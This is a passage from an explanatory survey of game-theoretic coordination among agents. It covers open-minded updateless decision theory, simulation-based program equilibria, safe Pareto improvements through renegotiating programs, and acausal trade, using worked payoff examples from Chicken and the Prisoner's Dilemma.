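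With the payoffs used above, if Alice assigns probability p to the crazy type, always going straight has an expected payoff of (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p. Swerving whenever the predictor goes straight has a payoff of −1, because both types go straight against that policy. So she should always go straight if p is below 2/11, or about 18 percent.

Suppose the crazy type never occurred to her. She adopts a policy of always going straight, and then sees the predictor coming straight at her. If she decides that she should have given the crazy type a probability of 1/2 from the start, then by that prior holding firm was worth −4.5, and she now wants to swerve. Macé and colleagues call an agent open-minded if it revises its policy in this way. The agent works out what its prior should have been, given the possibilities it now knows about, and follows the policy that would have been best by that prior,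 without conditioning on what it has seen.

Open-mindedness can leave Alice open to exploitation. Suppose an ordinary predictor knows that she will swerve once she thinks of a crazy driver. It can go straight to put the idea in her head, and she gets −1 instead of 1. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always avoid this kind of exploitation and also always choose the best policy by the revised prior. They prefer a rule that always chooses the best policy. To exploit Alice, the predictor has to know how she would respond to a possibility she hasn't thought of yet. Alice needs some principle for assigning probabilities to new possibilities.

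Demski took their side in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He argues that an updateless agent can solve a problem such as counterfactual mugging only if its prior describes the problem correctly, and a realistic agent has to learn such a prior. Suppose its starting prior gives a 50 percent chance to a world ruled by lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. The agent would then refuse to pay Omega on Earth for the sake of a reward from lizards that don't exist. As one remedy, he considers a rule under which the agent updates on each thing it learns after a delay, so it stays updateless about recent events. He is not sure this rule is right.

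Learning might also help with the common-prior problem. Demski suggested in 2019 that agents with carefully constructed veils of ignorance would be more likely to have matching veils. This would help Ann and Bob only if they learned similar things from similar experience and each had some reason to think the other had done so. With the same prior, they would still have to settle which of them swerves.

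### Programs that read each other

If agents can read each other's code, they don't have to guess each other's policies from a prior. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies games in which each player submits a program that takes the opponent's source code as input and returns an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies get 2 each, and a player who submitted anything else against this program would get at most 1. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that if two people write the program in slightly different ways, their programs will defect on each other. The players therefore need to settle on the same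 text beforehand, which is itself a coordination problem.

FairBot cooperates with any opponent that it can prove will cooperate, however that opponent's code is written. But if the opponent is a large neural network, FairBot may be unable to find such a proof. Cooper and colleagues therefore study programs that simulate their opponents instead. Oesterheld's earlier program cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one program cooperates without simulating, and every program above it in the chain copies that move. With ε at 5 percent, the chain contains 20 programs on average.

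This program also avoids NicerBot's flaw. If an opponent cooperates with probability a, the program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)a. By the earlier formula, the opponent's expected payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)a, which is highest when the opponent always cooperates. It then gets 2, compared with 1.1 if it always defects.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others. At the same ε, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that limits how deep the simulations go. The programs can then reach any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. They prove that programs of this kind can't reach all of these payoffs without shared random numbers. So the players need each other's code, the means to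 run it, and, in many games, shared random numbers.

Results in practice have been mixed. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Analysing code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' programs. The organisers of a later tournament gave the programs a safe way to simulate opponents instead.

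Reading each other's code doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach, either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that every pure equilibrium of the original game survives, because players can submit programs that ignore their input. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. In Chicken, "always go straight" and "always swerve" are in equilibrium whichever player submits which. If both players submit "always go straight", they crash even though each program can read the other's code.

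### Making a clash less costly

Agents that can't be sure of agreeing might at least limit the damage when they don't. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the players' policies that leaves nobody worse off, whatever policies they started with, and sometimes makes someone better off. For instance, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery in which each has the same chance of getting it as it would have had of winning a war.

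DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show when players would choose such changes for themselves. In their example, two people's AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, neither person gets anything. Each person might submit a program that always insists on her favourite slot, because she thinks the other's program will probably accept that slot. If both do this, they get nothing, even though each program could read the other.

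DiGiovanni and colleagues add a step called renegotiation. Each program computes what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow the original instructions. Here they could move to the third slot and get 1 each.

The players still have to agree on an improvement, so each program instead specifies a set of outcomes it would accept. The set can depend on the other program. A player can then accept the third slot from a stubborn opponent without losing the chance of her favourite slot against a flexible one. Under certain assumptions, each player is always willing to use a program that guarantees her at least her lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse.

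In Chicken, the worst efficient outcome for each driver is to swerve while the other goes straight, so the guarantee is −1 instead of −10. Two drivers determined to go straight could still get an average payoff of −1 each by drawing lots, with a 10 percent chance that they crash and a 90 percent chance that both swerve.

This result requires less agreement between the players than UDT seemed to. They don't have to share a prior, predict each other's programs correctly or have the same idea of fairness. But they must be able to read each other's code exactly and recognise a program that renegotiates. They also need a common rule for picking from the outcomes that both accept, though neither has reason to dispute the choice of rule. Each must be certain that the other won't treat her worse for being willing to renegotiate.

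"Safe" refers to a comparison of outcomes with the original demands held fixed, but players who expect a milder outcome when their demands conflict may demand more. If a clash in Chicken leaves each driver with only −1, going straight is never worse than swerving, whatever the other driver does. Both may then go straight and expect −1, when fear of a real crash might have led both to swerve and get 0. A player therefore has reason to renegotiate only with opponents who wouldn't raise their demands because of it, and it is still unclear how she could check this.

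Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe improvements that rely on commitments others can verify after the fact. They find efficient ways to tell, in some cases, whether such an improvement exists, and prove that the question is computationally hard in others.

### Trading without contact

Acausal trade requires agents to know more about each other than other kinds of coordination do. In it, two agents that can't communicate or affect one another each do something the other wants, because each expects the other to do the same. Suppose Ann and Bob can each pay 1 to give the other 3. If Ann thinks the probability that Bob pays is higher by Δ when she pays than when she doesn't, her expected gain from paying is 3Δ − 1, so she should pay if Δ is above 1/3.

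If Bob is an exact copy of Ann in the same situation, Δ is close to 1. If he is a stranger, she has to work out from general knowledge, without asking him, that someone like him exists, what he wants, and how much his choice depends on hers. She also has to consider other possible strangers, some of whom would want the opposite of what Bob wants. Δ can be zero even when Bob is very likely to pay. If he would pay whatever she did, she should keep her money.

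Kokotajlo expects commitment races to be especially intense here, because many other agents can predict each agent's thoughts. An agent can't bluff about having made a commitment, so it has a motive to commit before thinking for long. Soto thinks it unlikely that most highly advanced AI systems would be updateless in the same way, or would stand behind similar enough veils of ignorance to trade like this.
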